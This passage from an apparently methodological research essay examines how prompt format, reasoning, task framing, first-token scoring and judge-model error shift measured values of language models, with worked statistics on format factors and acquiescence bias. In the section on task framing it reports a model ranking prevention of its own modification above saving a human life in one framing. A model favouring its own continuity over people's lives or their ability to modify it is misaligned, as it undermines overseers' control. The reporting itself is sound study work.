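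The stricter versions of the prompt only specify the form of the reply, without demanding an opinion more firmly. A researcher who asks for a single letter because letters are easy to process probably also makes it harder for the model to decline.

The cultural study by Kabir and colleagues comes closest to testing how pressure to take a stance affects free-text answers. With English prompts, demanding a stance instead of inviting free expression lowered the average match with German answers by 12 points and raised the match with Bangladeshi answers by 6. So the demand can change results even when the prompt offers no options, although the invitation to speak freely may also have influenced the answers it was compared with.

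Pressuring models to choose can skew results if their reluctant answers favour one side, and Marcuzzi and colleagues have some evidence that they do. Models that had to choose between two people without any relevant information sometimes wrote that they were picking at random. The researchers found these replies by keyword and checked whether the model picked the same side again when the two options swapped places. Random picks would match half the time, but these matched more than 55 per cent of the time in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and data set.

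Explicitly telling the models to answer at random reduced the gap for some of them. On StereoSet, it fell from 65 points to 3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but stayed at 63 for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. A model that claims to be indifferent can therefore still lean consistently one way when forced to choose. This lean isn't necessarily a value, because the StereoSet question is which of two associations is more unusual, and a model that has learned common stereotypes will lean one way.

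### Room to reason

Reasoning is the easiest of the five changes to isolate because researchers can let a model reason before it answers a closed question, just as it can in an essay. Several studies have done this, and their results conflict on how reasoning affects the answer.

In Marcuzzi and colleagues' comparisons, reasoning made the models' choices much more one-sided. On RedditBias, every model's gap was at most 22 points when it answered directly and at least 51 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the results also varied less across 54 wordings of the prompt. Reasoning made little difference when the models judged one person at a time with a yes or no. The researchers conclude that reasoning reinforces bias and makes it more stable.

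A small gap can mean that a model is even-handed, or that its answers don't depend on what the options say. Each question was asked in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" would get a gap of zero. On a question about which association is more unusual, a model should get a larger gap once its answers start to depend on what the options say.

But reasoning doesn't reliably remove position bias either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models choose between economic options with and without an explanation first. The estimated position bias was larger in size for all four when they explained first, and for Qwen 3 it also changed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141. Their choices generally became more deterministic too, so reasoning seems to make models choose more consistently, sometimes because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt.

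Reasoning can also shift the values a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that reasoning moved models towards conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Reasoning also made them 10 to 14 per cent less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical cues in the prompt, but more responsive to risk. The paper also reports that the direction of the shift depends on whether a model has had alignment training, so a single correction for reasoning wouldn't work for every model.

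Those shifts come mostly from older or smaller models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five more recent models on 100 moral scenarios with their built-in reasoning on and off. The majority verdict of three runs changed on 1 per cent of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, and this label changed on 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

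Even these modest figures probably include some noise, since the three runs within a single setting gave different verdicts on up to 7 scenarios and different frameworks on 4 to 22. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's answers may have stayed steady only because it hardly reasoned. Gemini's lowest setting, which was used as "off", still allows a little reasoning.

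Madur also reports that reasoning increased agreement between the models on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. But Madur chose those scenarios for their initial disagreement, and if some of that disagreement was due to chance, it would shrink in any second run. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement was practically the same with and without reasoning.

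Results are similar when models predict people's survey answers. Ahnert and colleagues compared a structured reply with and without a field for reasoning before the answer. With the reasoning field, predictions were slightly worse for individual votes in three elections and slightly better for a set of questions on social change.

A model may make its choice before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple statistical classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal activity, in some cases before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. When the researchers shifted that activity towards the opposite decision, the model changed its decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and its written reasoning often justified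 the new decision. Deciding whether to call a tool is very different from judging euthanasia, but the result is a reason not to assume that the arguments in a model's essay caused its verdict.

### The same two options in five tasks

An essay prompt also sets a task. A blog post has readers, a tone and usually a narrator, and a model may write what suits them. Trhlik and colleagues tested how much the task matters by keeping the forced choice and changing only the model's supposed task.

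Four versions of the prompt opened by naming a task (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog), then gave the question with options A and B and told the model to reason within that task and pick one. A fifth version asked the question without a task. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two sizes of Llama 3, and together they made more than 1.2 million decisions. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens, but the general pattern also appeared when they had to answer with a single token.

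In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs. Four of the questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, had a factual basis. Five versions of the prompt make ten pairs of versions, so with six questions and five models there were

10 × 6 × 5 = 300

comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of them, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The researchers then checked whether any change to the prompt would have done the same. For the larger Llama model, rewording the question had a significant effect in 10 per cent of tests and changing the temperature in 5 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for changing the task.

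A statistically significant shift can be small. The gap between the average ranks of richer northern countries and poorer southern ones, on a list of 15, moved by 1.9 places on matters of taste and 0.4 on factual questions. Some of the 37 per cent also has little to do with values. Claude's choices shifted in 14 of 20 comparisons on democracy and life expectancy, a higher rate than its 19 of 40 on matters of taste, though the facts are the same in a school essay as in a news article. A statistical test can probably detect very slight changes when a model answers a factual question almost the same way every time.

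However, the shifts were fairly consistent in direction. Compared with its own average, every model favoured southern countries more in the video blog and northern ones more when there was no task. A bare question is therefore another context rather than a neutral baseline. It also produced the most hedged reasoning of the five contexts.

The other experiment repeated the utility measurements of Mazeika and colleagues on 50 outcomes. The broad order changed little between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Most of that stability comes from differences nobody would expect a task to erase, such as the one between a nuclear war and a small gift of money. Within the outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar tasks averaged 0.71 across models and was 0.42 for Qwen. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing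 one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three versions.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratios between the utilities of two outcomes, with "no change" fixed at zero. Across all pairs of outcomes, the highest rate in any task was a median of 2.47 times the lowest. For example, if outcome A is worth twice as much as B in a news article but only 0.8 times as much in a Reddit post, and the other tasks fall in between, the rate varies by a factor of 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5.

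That figure compares the two most extreme of the five versions. The typical change between any two versions was 1.55-fold. Ratios become erratic when one of the utilities is close to zero, which probably explains why the top 5 per cent of pairs moved 38-fold or more. The researchers checked the effects of rewording and temperature on the country questions, not on these rates, so it is unclear how much the rates would have moved anyway. Measuring everything against a fixed outcome, such as receiving $1 million, avoids some of these problems. On that measure, the value of a life still changed by a median factor of 1.89.

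The answers changed between versions even though all five offered the same two options, with no neutral answer, and none needed a judge to interpret an essay. So when a model agrees with a proposition on a questionnaire but argues against it in a blog post, the questionnaire's missing options may explain the difference, but so may the task of writing a blog post.

To separate the two, researchers would need to ask the same questions in several tasks, with and without options in each. None of the studies described so far does this. Trhlik and colleagues collected free text from nine models on 100 topics in the same five contexts and scored it for emotion and personality. The models ranked differently across contexts (agreement between the rankings was 0.66, where 1 is perfect), but their scores were so close that small changes could reorder them.

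It is also unclear whether a task changes a model's preferences or only its estimate of what the user wants. A video blog script is written for the user to say, so a model could write different scripts for different people even if its own view stayed the same.

### Reading the wrong word

Some differences between formats come from how answers are scored. Researchers who rely on first-token probabilities don't look at the written reply, and the most probable letter can differ from the one the model would choose in that reply.

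Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" 95 per cent of the time, with "C" 3 per cent and with "A" 2 per cent. Among the letters, C is the most probable, so the recorded answer is C. But suppose that after "Sure" the model goes on to pick A in 80 per cent of cases. It then writes A in

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.02 = 78 per cent

of its replies. The first-token method has measured how the model would answer if it began with a bare letter, which it rarely does.

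Wang and colleagues found that the first token often disagreed with the written answer in older models. The two disagreed on as many as 66 per cent of the survey questions for the smallest Llama 2, partly because the written answer was often a refusal, and on as few as 13 per cent for the largest. Showing the model a sample question with "Answer: C" made the problem worse. With the sample, C was the most probable letter about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2, up from 32 per cent under the strictest instruction without a sample.

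On factual exam questions, where there is a right answer, the smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0 per cent by its written answers and 34.9 by its first tokens. The written answers were also more consistent when the options changed places, for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) confirmed that written answers are more robust, except where the two readings mostly agree anyway. (Part of the stability may come from refusals. A model that refuses a question in every order is perfectly consistent.)

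Ahnert and colleagues later found that written answers limited to the valid options were far more consistent than first-token probabilities and about as consistent as free text. They also predicted how individual people had voted in three elections slightly better than free text did. Two attempts to fix the first-token method helped less. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between versions of a question presented differently rose from 0.27 to 0.32 when the reply had to start with "My answer is", and to 0.53 when only valid options could come first.

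If these results for simulated respondents carry over to a model's own values, much of the instability found in multiple-choice answers comes from reading the answer from the first token, not from the list of options. Comparing an essay with a first-token answer would then overstate the effect of removing the options.

### The judge's mistakes

Free text needs a judge, and the judge's errors become part of the result. Suppose a judge model has to count the essays that express a certain attitude. Let *p* be the true share of such essays. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of them that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other essays that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is then

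observed = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

The right-hand side equals FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR). Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing gives

*p* = (observed − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

The correction can be large. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, report a TPR of 0.38 and an FPR of 0.03 for a panel of three judges that had to agree unanimously. If such a panel flags 10 per cent of a model's answers, the true share is

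(0.10 − 0.03) ÷ (0.38 − 0.03) = 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 20 per cent.

In 1,000 answers, 200 would express the attitude. The panel would correctly flag 76 of them and miss 124. It would also wrongly flag 24 of the other 800, for a total of 100 flagged answers.

Now let the FPR be 0.06 instead. The same observed 10 per cent implies

(0.10 − 0.06) ÷ (0.38 − 0.06) = 0.04 ÷ 0.32 = 12.5 per cent.

Three extra false alarms per hundred cut the estimate by more than a third. An uncertainty of that size is realistic because researchers estimate both rates from a limited number of human-labelled answers, here 200. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes less stable as TPR − FPR shrinks. With a difference of 0.35, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of nearly three points in the corrected share.

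Most studies of values report how often the judge agrees with human readers, which can hide a weak judge. If 5 per cent of essays express an attitude, a judge with the panel's error rates labels

0.05 × 0.38 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 94 per cent

of them correctly, while missing most of the essays it is supposed to find. The agreement rates of 87 to 99 per cent in the political and cultural studies are reassuring where agreement and disagreement are both common. They are much less so for rare answers.

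The correction also assumes that each text has a correct label. Moore and colleagues' judge had to classify paragraphs as support or opposition, so a balanced paragraph had no correct label. Adjusting for error rates cannot fix this, so the judge needs a neutral category.

If a judge has the same error rates for every model, its errors shrink the measured differences between models but keep their order. Error rates that differ between models are a worse problem. Fiedler had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. For one judge, TPR − FPR was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. Applying one model's error rates to both could reverse the comparison and produce a confidence interval that excluded the true result.

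The same could happen with values. Suppose the judge flags 10 per cent of model A's essays and 11 per cent of model B's. Its TPR is 0.38 for both models, but its FPR is 0.03 for A and 0.06 for B, perhaps because B writes more bluntly. The corrected shares are 20 per cent for A and about 16 per cent for B, so a study that reported the raw figures would rank the models in the wrong order.

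## How would a shared format factor show itself?

If there were a shared format factor, the same models would score too high, or too low, on tests of quite different traits because the tests share a format. Most studies so far compare one test across formats, so they can show that format affects scores without showing this pattern. A shared factor matters for batteries of tests because averaging the scores partly cancels errors specific to single tests, but not an error that all the tests share.

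### Shifts, reorderings and factors

Suppose researchers give three models two tests, one of economic views and one of respect for tradition, each in a forced-choice and a free-text version. They subtract each model's free-text score from its forced-choice score on each test. The table shows three invented sets of results, in points.

| Effect of forced choice | Economic views (models A, B, C) | Respect for tradition (models A, B, C) |
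|---|---|---|
| Shift | +10, +10, +10 | +10, +10, +10 |
| Reordering | +10, 0, −10 | −5, +10, −5 |
| Format factor | +10, 0, −10 | +10, 0, −10 |

A shift changes every model's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. In a reordering, the scores change by different amounts, so models with similar scores can change places, but a model's change on one test doesn't predict its change on the other. With a format factor, forced choice raises A's scores and lowers C's on both tests. Someone who saw only the forced-choice scores might conclude that free-market views and traditionalism go together in language models.

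The average difference between formats measures a shift. The spread of these differences, minus the spread expected from running the same test twice, measures reordering. If there is a format factor, the differences on one test will correlate with the differences on another.

Reversed answers are therefore weak evidence for a format factor. GPT-3.5's 19 reversals on the Political Compass Test and Mistral's 23 all went the same way, so a shift with a little reordering could explain them. Comparing the test's two scales can't reveal a factor either, because with only two models, any two sets of differences that vary between the models will correlate at exactly +1 or −1.

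A tendency to agree with statements produces a shift if all models share it equally, and a format factor if some are more prone to it than others. The factor can lower the correlation between two tests. If agreeing raises the score on one test and lowers it on the other, models more prone to agree will score higher on the first and lower on the second. So researchers have to check whether agreeing raises or lowers the score on each test before they rule out a format factor.

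### Crossing traits with formats

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the standard method for detecting such a factor. It treats every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. One test can't show which of the two produced a score, so the paper proposes measuring several traits by each of several methods and correlating every test with every other. The resulting table is a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A response format is one kind of method, and the smallest useful matrix has two traits and two formats. The correlations here are invented.

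| | Economic views, forced choice | Tradition, forced choice | Economic views, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tradition, forced choice** | 0.4 | | |
| **Economic views, free text** | 0.3 | 0 | |
| **Tradition, free text** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The two correlations of 0.3 are the evidence of convergent validity, since each compares one trait across two formats. Campbell and Fiske wanted such correlations to be clearly above zero and higher than those between tests that share neither trait nor format, and these meet both conditions. Ideally, they should also be higher than the correlations between different traits in one format, but they aren't, so a model's forced-choice score on economic views predicts its forced-choice score on tradition better than it predicts its economic views in free text.

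Campbell and Fiske found the same failure in most of the matrices they could collect from the psychology of their time. In one, from Mayo's study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the two correlated at only 0.10. The ratings seem to reflect a halo effect, in which raters who admire someone in one respect rate them higher in others. The ratings of intelligence also correlated equally, at 0.46, with the objective measures of intelligence and effort. Mayo's figures show that one method can have a strong factor of its own while another has almost none, so a factor in forced-choice tests wouldn't imply an equally strong one in free text.

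### Ten tests that agree and are wrong

Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models*, set out the equation that researchers commonly use for such data. A simplified version is

score = λ × trait + γ × format + error.

"Trait" is how much of the trait a language model has, and "format" is how strongly the format moves that model's score. λ and γ are their respective weights. A reordering of the models that occurs on only one test counts as error here. A uniform shift would add a constant to every score, which has no effect on correlations.

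Let the trait, the format and the score each have a variance of 1. If trait, format and error are uncorrelated, the variance of the score splits into three parts,

λ² + γ² + error variance = 1.

If λ² = 0.3, γ² = 0.4 and the error variance is 0.3, each test has a total variance of 1. If different traits are also uncorrelated with each other, and so are different formats, the correlation between two tests equals the variance they share. Two tests of different traits in one format share only the format variance, so they correlate at γ² = 0.4. Two tests of one trait in different formats share only the trait variance, so they correlate at λ² = 0.3. These are the figures in the matrix above.

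Real traits are often correlated. If economic views and tradition truly correlated at 0.5, the tests would correlate at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.55 within a format and at 0.15 between formats. The gap is still 0.4. The evidence for a format factor is how much the correlation falls when the formats differ. A high correlation between forced-choice tests is not enough, because correlated traits also raise it.

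Now suppose researchers measure one trait with ten forced-choice tests and average the results. Every pair of tests shares both trait and format, so every pair correlates at 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. To check a set of tests, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, an index of how well the tests agree. For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*,

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 7 ÷ 7.3 = 0.96.

Most researchers would call that excellent. But the average still contains all of the format variance, because every test has the same format. Only the errors cancel, which cuts their variance to a tenth, or 0.03. The variance of the average is

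0.3 + 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.73,

and its correlation with the trait is

√(0.3 ÷ 0.73) = 0.64.

Adding more tests in the same format barely helps. Infinitely many tests would eliminate the error but leave the format variance, so the correlation can't rise above √(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.65.

Replacing some of the tests does help. With eight forced-choice tests and two in free text, the format part of the average is 0.8 of one format and 0.2 of the other. Its variance is

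0.4 × (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.272,

which brings the total to 0.602 and the correlation with the trait to √(0.3 ÷ 0.602) = 0.71. For an even split, the format variance is 0.4 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.2, the total is 0.53 and the correlation is 0.75.

| Ten tests of one trait | Format variance in the average | Correlation with the trait | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one format | 0.400 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
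| Eight and two | 0.272 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Five and five | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Across the three batteries, alpha falls as the measurement gets better. Alpha rises with any agreement between tests, including agreement on a shared mistake, so a researcher who chose the battery with the highest alpha would choose the worst one. Two tests, one in each format, would correlate with the trait at √(0.3 ÷ 0.65) = 0.68, which is higher than any number of tests in a single format could reach.

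These gains depend on the formats having little in common. Forced choice and an essay with a compulsory stance, for example, both push the model to take a side, which may shift the same models' results in both formats. If the two format factors correlated at 0.5, an even split would reach 0.69 instead of 0.75.

### What a strong first factor can mean

Researchers often look for structure in a battery of tests with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among the tests by a few unobserved quantities called factors. The first factor accounts for the most variation. A large first factor does not necessarily measure a trait, though researchers may be tempted to name it after one.

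Take ten forced-choice tests of ten unrelated traits, with the same numbers as before. Every pair of tests correlates at 0.4. The first factor (strictly, the first principal component) then accounts for

(1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 46 per cent

of the total variance, and alpha is 0.87. The average score correlates at 0.93 with the format and measures no general trait, because there isn't one. A single trait with λ² = 0.4 and no format effect would produce exactly the same correlations, so no analysis of those ten tests could tell the two apart.

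A third candidate is a wish to look good or, in a language model, training that favours answers people approve of. A model that gives the admirable answer on honesty will probably also give it on fairness and kindness. Campbell and Fiske point out that whether this is a trait or a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Model size may also matter. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite Kearns's finding that simple factor analyses of model evaluations tend to pick up size instead of specific abilities.

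If the shared factor comes from the forced-choice format, the correlations between traits should drop when one of the two tests is in free text. They would persist if they came from a general trait, and might persist if they came from a tendency to give flattering answers, since a model can also describe itself favorably in an essay. Separating these two explanations requires a different experiment, such as telling models to make a good impression or pairing statements that sound equally desirable, as Okada and colleagues did.

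The change in format must be large enough, though. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, some with items in words and others with items in pictures. Tests with the same type of item but different subjects correlated at 0.63 and 0.64. Tests of the same subject with different types of item correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, and tests that shared neither correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Philip Vernon attributed 61 per cent of the systematic variance to a general factor, 21.5 per cent to the type of item and 11.5 per cent to the subject.

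One can roughly reproduce those estimates by subtraction. Tests that share neither subject nor item type correlate at 0.47 on average. Sharing the item type adds 0.165, and sharing the subject adds 0.09. Dividing these three figures by the tests' average reliability of 0.77 gives 61, 21 and 12 per cent.

The general factor could be practical experience that teaches people about both engines and wiring. Campbell and Fiske note that it could equally come from what all the tests had in common, such as multiple-choice questions, machine-read answer sheets and differences in how hard people tried. Because the word and picture tests shared some features of their format, 21.5 per cent is only a minimum for the effect of format. A study that compared five wordings of a forced-choice prompt would have the same problem, because any effect of forced choice itself would appear in all five and look like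 a trait.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would measure every trait in every format, using the same language models throughout. Campbell and Fiske explain that if a researcher instead measures traits A and B by questionnaire and trait C by observing behaviour, A and B may correlate with each other and not with C purely because they share a method. Sakhawat and colleagues propose a multitrait-multimethod scheme for language models, but it classifies existing metrics and doesn't cross traits with methods, so it can't separate a trait from the method used to measure it. Paraphrasing, for instance, appears in it only as a way to measure instability.

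Two traits in two formats are enough to explain the idea but too few to estimate the equation. They yield six correlations, but if λ and γ can differ from test to test, there are nine unknowns (four values of λ, four of γ, and the correlation between the traits). Three traits in two formats yield fifteen correlations for fifteen unknowns, and Oberski and colleagues set three traits as the minimum. More would be better, because we can only detect that the equation is wrong if there are more correlations than unknowns. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including traits that nobody expects to be related.

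The propositions should be the same in every format, and agreement should raise the score on half of them and lower it on the other half. Otherwise a change of content could be mistaken for a change of format, or a tendency to agree could be mistaken for a trait. The free-text answers need more than one judge model, because a judge that favours certain writing styles would shift the same models' scores on every free-text test and so create a format factor of its own. Each test also has to be run more than once. Campbell and Fiske warn that an unreliable test can make method variance look larger than it is, because noise in one format weakens the correlations across formats but not the correlations within the other format.

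The hardest requirement to meet is testing enough language models. Oberski and colleagues recommend at least 500 cases for their more general version of the equation, and most studies of models' values have tested fewer than 25 models. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72, which is consistent with either no format factor or a very large one. With 100 models, the interval is 0.22 to 0.55. Asking each model more questions doesn't solve this, because a factor describes differences between models. The 156,240 responses that Wright and colleagues collected from six models therefore count as only six cases.

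Models from the same developer also aren't independent, because they share training data, methods and policies on what to decline. If 20 models came from five developers and each developer's models were nearly identical, the study would effectively have five cases, and the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.4 would stretch from about −0.75 to 0.95. A single developer that trained its models to avoid strong answers could create a correlation across the whole battery. Researchers should therefore resample whole developers instead of individual models, and check whether the result holds when any one developer is left out.

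If there is a shared format factor, tests of different traits should correlate more strongly within a format than between formats (or more negatively, where the scoring runs in opposite directions), and this should hold across developers. If the correlations were about the same within and between formats, format effects would be much less of a concern for a battery built in one format.

### What exams show

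Education has the largest body of evidence on closed and open formats, because exam boards have long wanted to know whether cheap multiple-choice questions can replace written answers. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, combined 102 studies. People scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on closed questions, and scores in the two formats correlated at 0.67. Only the correlation helps show whether the formats rank people differently, because an equal rise in everyone's scores, however large, would leave the ranking unchanged.

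Some of the gap between 0.67 and 1 is noise. A 2003 meta-analysis by Rodriguez also found an average of 0.67 before correcting for unreliability. The review *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* gives Rodriguez's figures, presumably after correction, as 0.92 when both formats used the same question and 0.85 when the questions differed. Using the same question therefore brings the formats only slightly closer.

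Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, applied factor analysis to American Advanced Placement exams in computer science and chemistry, which secondary-school students take for college credit. The written sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections, though the written answers also shared a small additional factor.

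*Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016) reports corrected correlations for ten Advanced Placement exams that vary by subject, from 0.96 in physics to 0.77 in English literature, with the history exams at around 0.9. In the equation above, the corrected correlation equals λ² ÷ (λ² + γ²) if the weights are the same in both formats. Its square root is the highest correlation with the trait that tests in one format can reach, however many are combined. That limit is 0.98 for physics and 0.88 for English literature. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, the corrected correlation is only 0.43 and the limit is 0.65.

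When format matters so little, mixing formats should achieve little. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, checked this with two international tests of fourth-graders, one in reading and one in mathematics. They lengthened a multiple-choice scale with either more multiple-choice questions or written ones, and the choice made very little difference to the scale's reliability or its correlation with school grades. The equation also predicts only a small gain. If physics had the worked example's error variance of 0.3, switching from ten tests in one format to an even split would raise the correlation with the trait from 0.96 to 0.97.

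Most of these studies look at one subject at a time, so they can't show whether the students who benefit from multiple choice in physics also benefit from it in history. They can limit how large a format factor could be, but they can't identify one. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), by contrast, 199 eighth-grade students answered the same mathematical and verbal questions in one written and two multiple-choice formats. Only the written test of verbal comprehension seemed to measure something different, which is evidence against a general skill at multiple choice.

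The part that the formats don't share isn't always error either. In *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?*, a study of university economics courses, the part of students' written scores that their multiple-choice scores couldn't explain was related to their results in a later exam. The written answers measured some knowledge of economics that the multiple-choice questions didn't.

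There are good reasons to doubt that the reassuring results from exams carry over to opinions. An exam question has a correct answer, and a student who knows it can usually both recognise it and write it down. Opinion questions have no correct answer that would make a model's questionnaire and essay responses agree. Students also want as many marks as possible in either format, and answering "it depends" rarely earns any, whereas a language model may have learned to decline political questions in conversation but to follow instructions when told to answer with a letter. Schult and Sparfeldt also note that exam developers often drop questions that fit poorly with the rest. Many tests of models' values have had no comparable screening.

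Students also differ greatly in how much physics they know. Language models trained on similar texts may differ far less in their values, and the effect of format has to be judged against those differences. In the physics exam, knowledge of physics accounts for 96 per cent of the reliable variance and format for 4 per cent. If the variance in students' knowledge had been a tenth as large and the effect of format had stayed the same, the corrected correlation would have been 0.096 ÷ 0.136, or 0.71.

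## Do tests in the same format share a factor in practice?

Tests that have models rate statements do share a source of variation, because some models lean towards the high end of the rating scale and others towards the low end, largely regardless of the statement's content. But nobody has found a broader factor shared by all closed formats, and the best comparison so far is evidence against a strong one. Nobody seems to have run the decisive study, which would measure several traits with both forced choice and free text in a large sample of models, so the evidence comes from studies designed for other purposes.

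*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to apply Campbell and Fiske's matrix to language models, with the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory (BFI) as the two methods. Both questionnaires ask the respondent to rate statements, and both measure the same five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers took strong correlations between the two as a sign that both captured the same personality. But anything that affects ratings in general could also produce such correlations, so the two questionnaires arguably count as a single method.

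Tests in the same format can correlate as theory predicts and still fail to predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations. The scores correlated as expected (sexism correlated positively with racism, for example) but didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks such as writing reference letters. A general habit of giving high ratings can't explain all of these correlations, because the one between valuing fairness and hostile sexism was negative. But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which suggests that the scale itself affected the ratings.

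### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured this effect directly in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-statement version of the IPIP-NEO, in which agreeing with roughly half the statements about each trait indicates less of that trait. The neuroticism statements, for example, include "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Anyone who answers based on what the statements say will tend to agree with one and disagree with the other.

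Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the 33 worried statements tended to agree less with the 27 calm ones. Average agreement with the two sets correlated at −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more strongly that they worry also tended to agree more strongly that they keep their cool. The other four traits showed the same contrast, with correlations between +0.61 and +0.81 for models and between −0.69 and −0.75 for people.

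These correlations are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the lean. Call a model's trait θ, its lean *b* and the midpoint of the scale *m*. Leaving noise aside, its average rating is θ + *b* on statements that run with the trait and 2*m* − θ + *b* on statements that run against it. The lean pushes both averages the same way, and the trait pushes them apart. If trait and lean are unrelated across models, the two averages correlate at

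*r* = (var *b* − var θ) ÷ (var *b* + var θ),

so the lean's share of the variance is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. For neuroticism that is 84 per cent for the models and 9 per cent for people. Meyer and colleagues' own estimates across the five traits are 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

How much of this ends up in a test score depends on the wording of the test. Researchers normally flip the ratings of statements that run against the trait before averaging. If a share *p* of the statements run against it, the score is

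θ + (1 − 2*p*)*b*.

An evenly balanced test cancels the lean, and a test with no such statements keeps all of it. Suppose two tests measure unrelated traits, each model has the same lean on both, and the variance splits as it does for neuroticism. The scores would correlate as follows.

| Share of statements that run against the trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| A quarter | 0.57 | 0.02 |
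| Two fifths | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Half | 0 | 0 |

A questionnaire with no reverse-scored statements can therefore work fairly well for people but measure little in language models besides their tendency to favor one end of the answer scale.

The table assumes that the same models lean the same way on different traits, which is what makes the lean a factor. The percentages can't prove this, because they describe one trait at a time. But it is very likely, since a lean that doesn't depend on a statement's content is unlikely to change with the subject. It is certain for five of the 56 models, which gave the same number to all 300 statements. Without those five, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

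Sycophancy doesn't fully explain the lean, because some models lean towards disagreement. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the lean declined only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models leaned less. They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and had about twice that person's lean on openness and extraversion. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They restricted the open-weight models to valid options, but let the proprietary models write text and then extracted the number from it.

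Meyer and colleagues also included tests of risk-taking, such as lotteries in which a model chooses between options A and B. A habit of choosing "B" affects these tests in the same way that a habit of giving high ratings affects rating scales. Across all 29 tests, how reliable a test appeared depended almost entirely on for how many of its items the trait and the model's habit favored opposite answers. As in the worked example with Cronbach's alpha, tests in these real data looked reliable because their items shared a bias.

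### Questionnaires and likely replies

Balanced wording removes the lean, but not everything that rating tests may have in common. Models might also share a way of presenting themselves when they recognise what a questionnaire is about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence for this.

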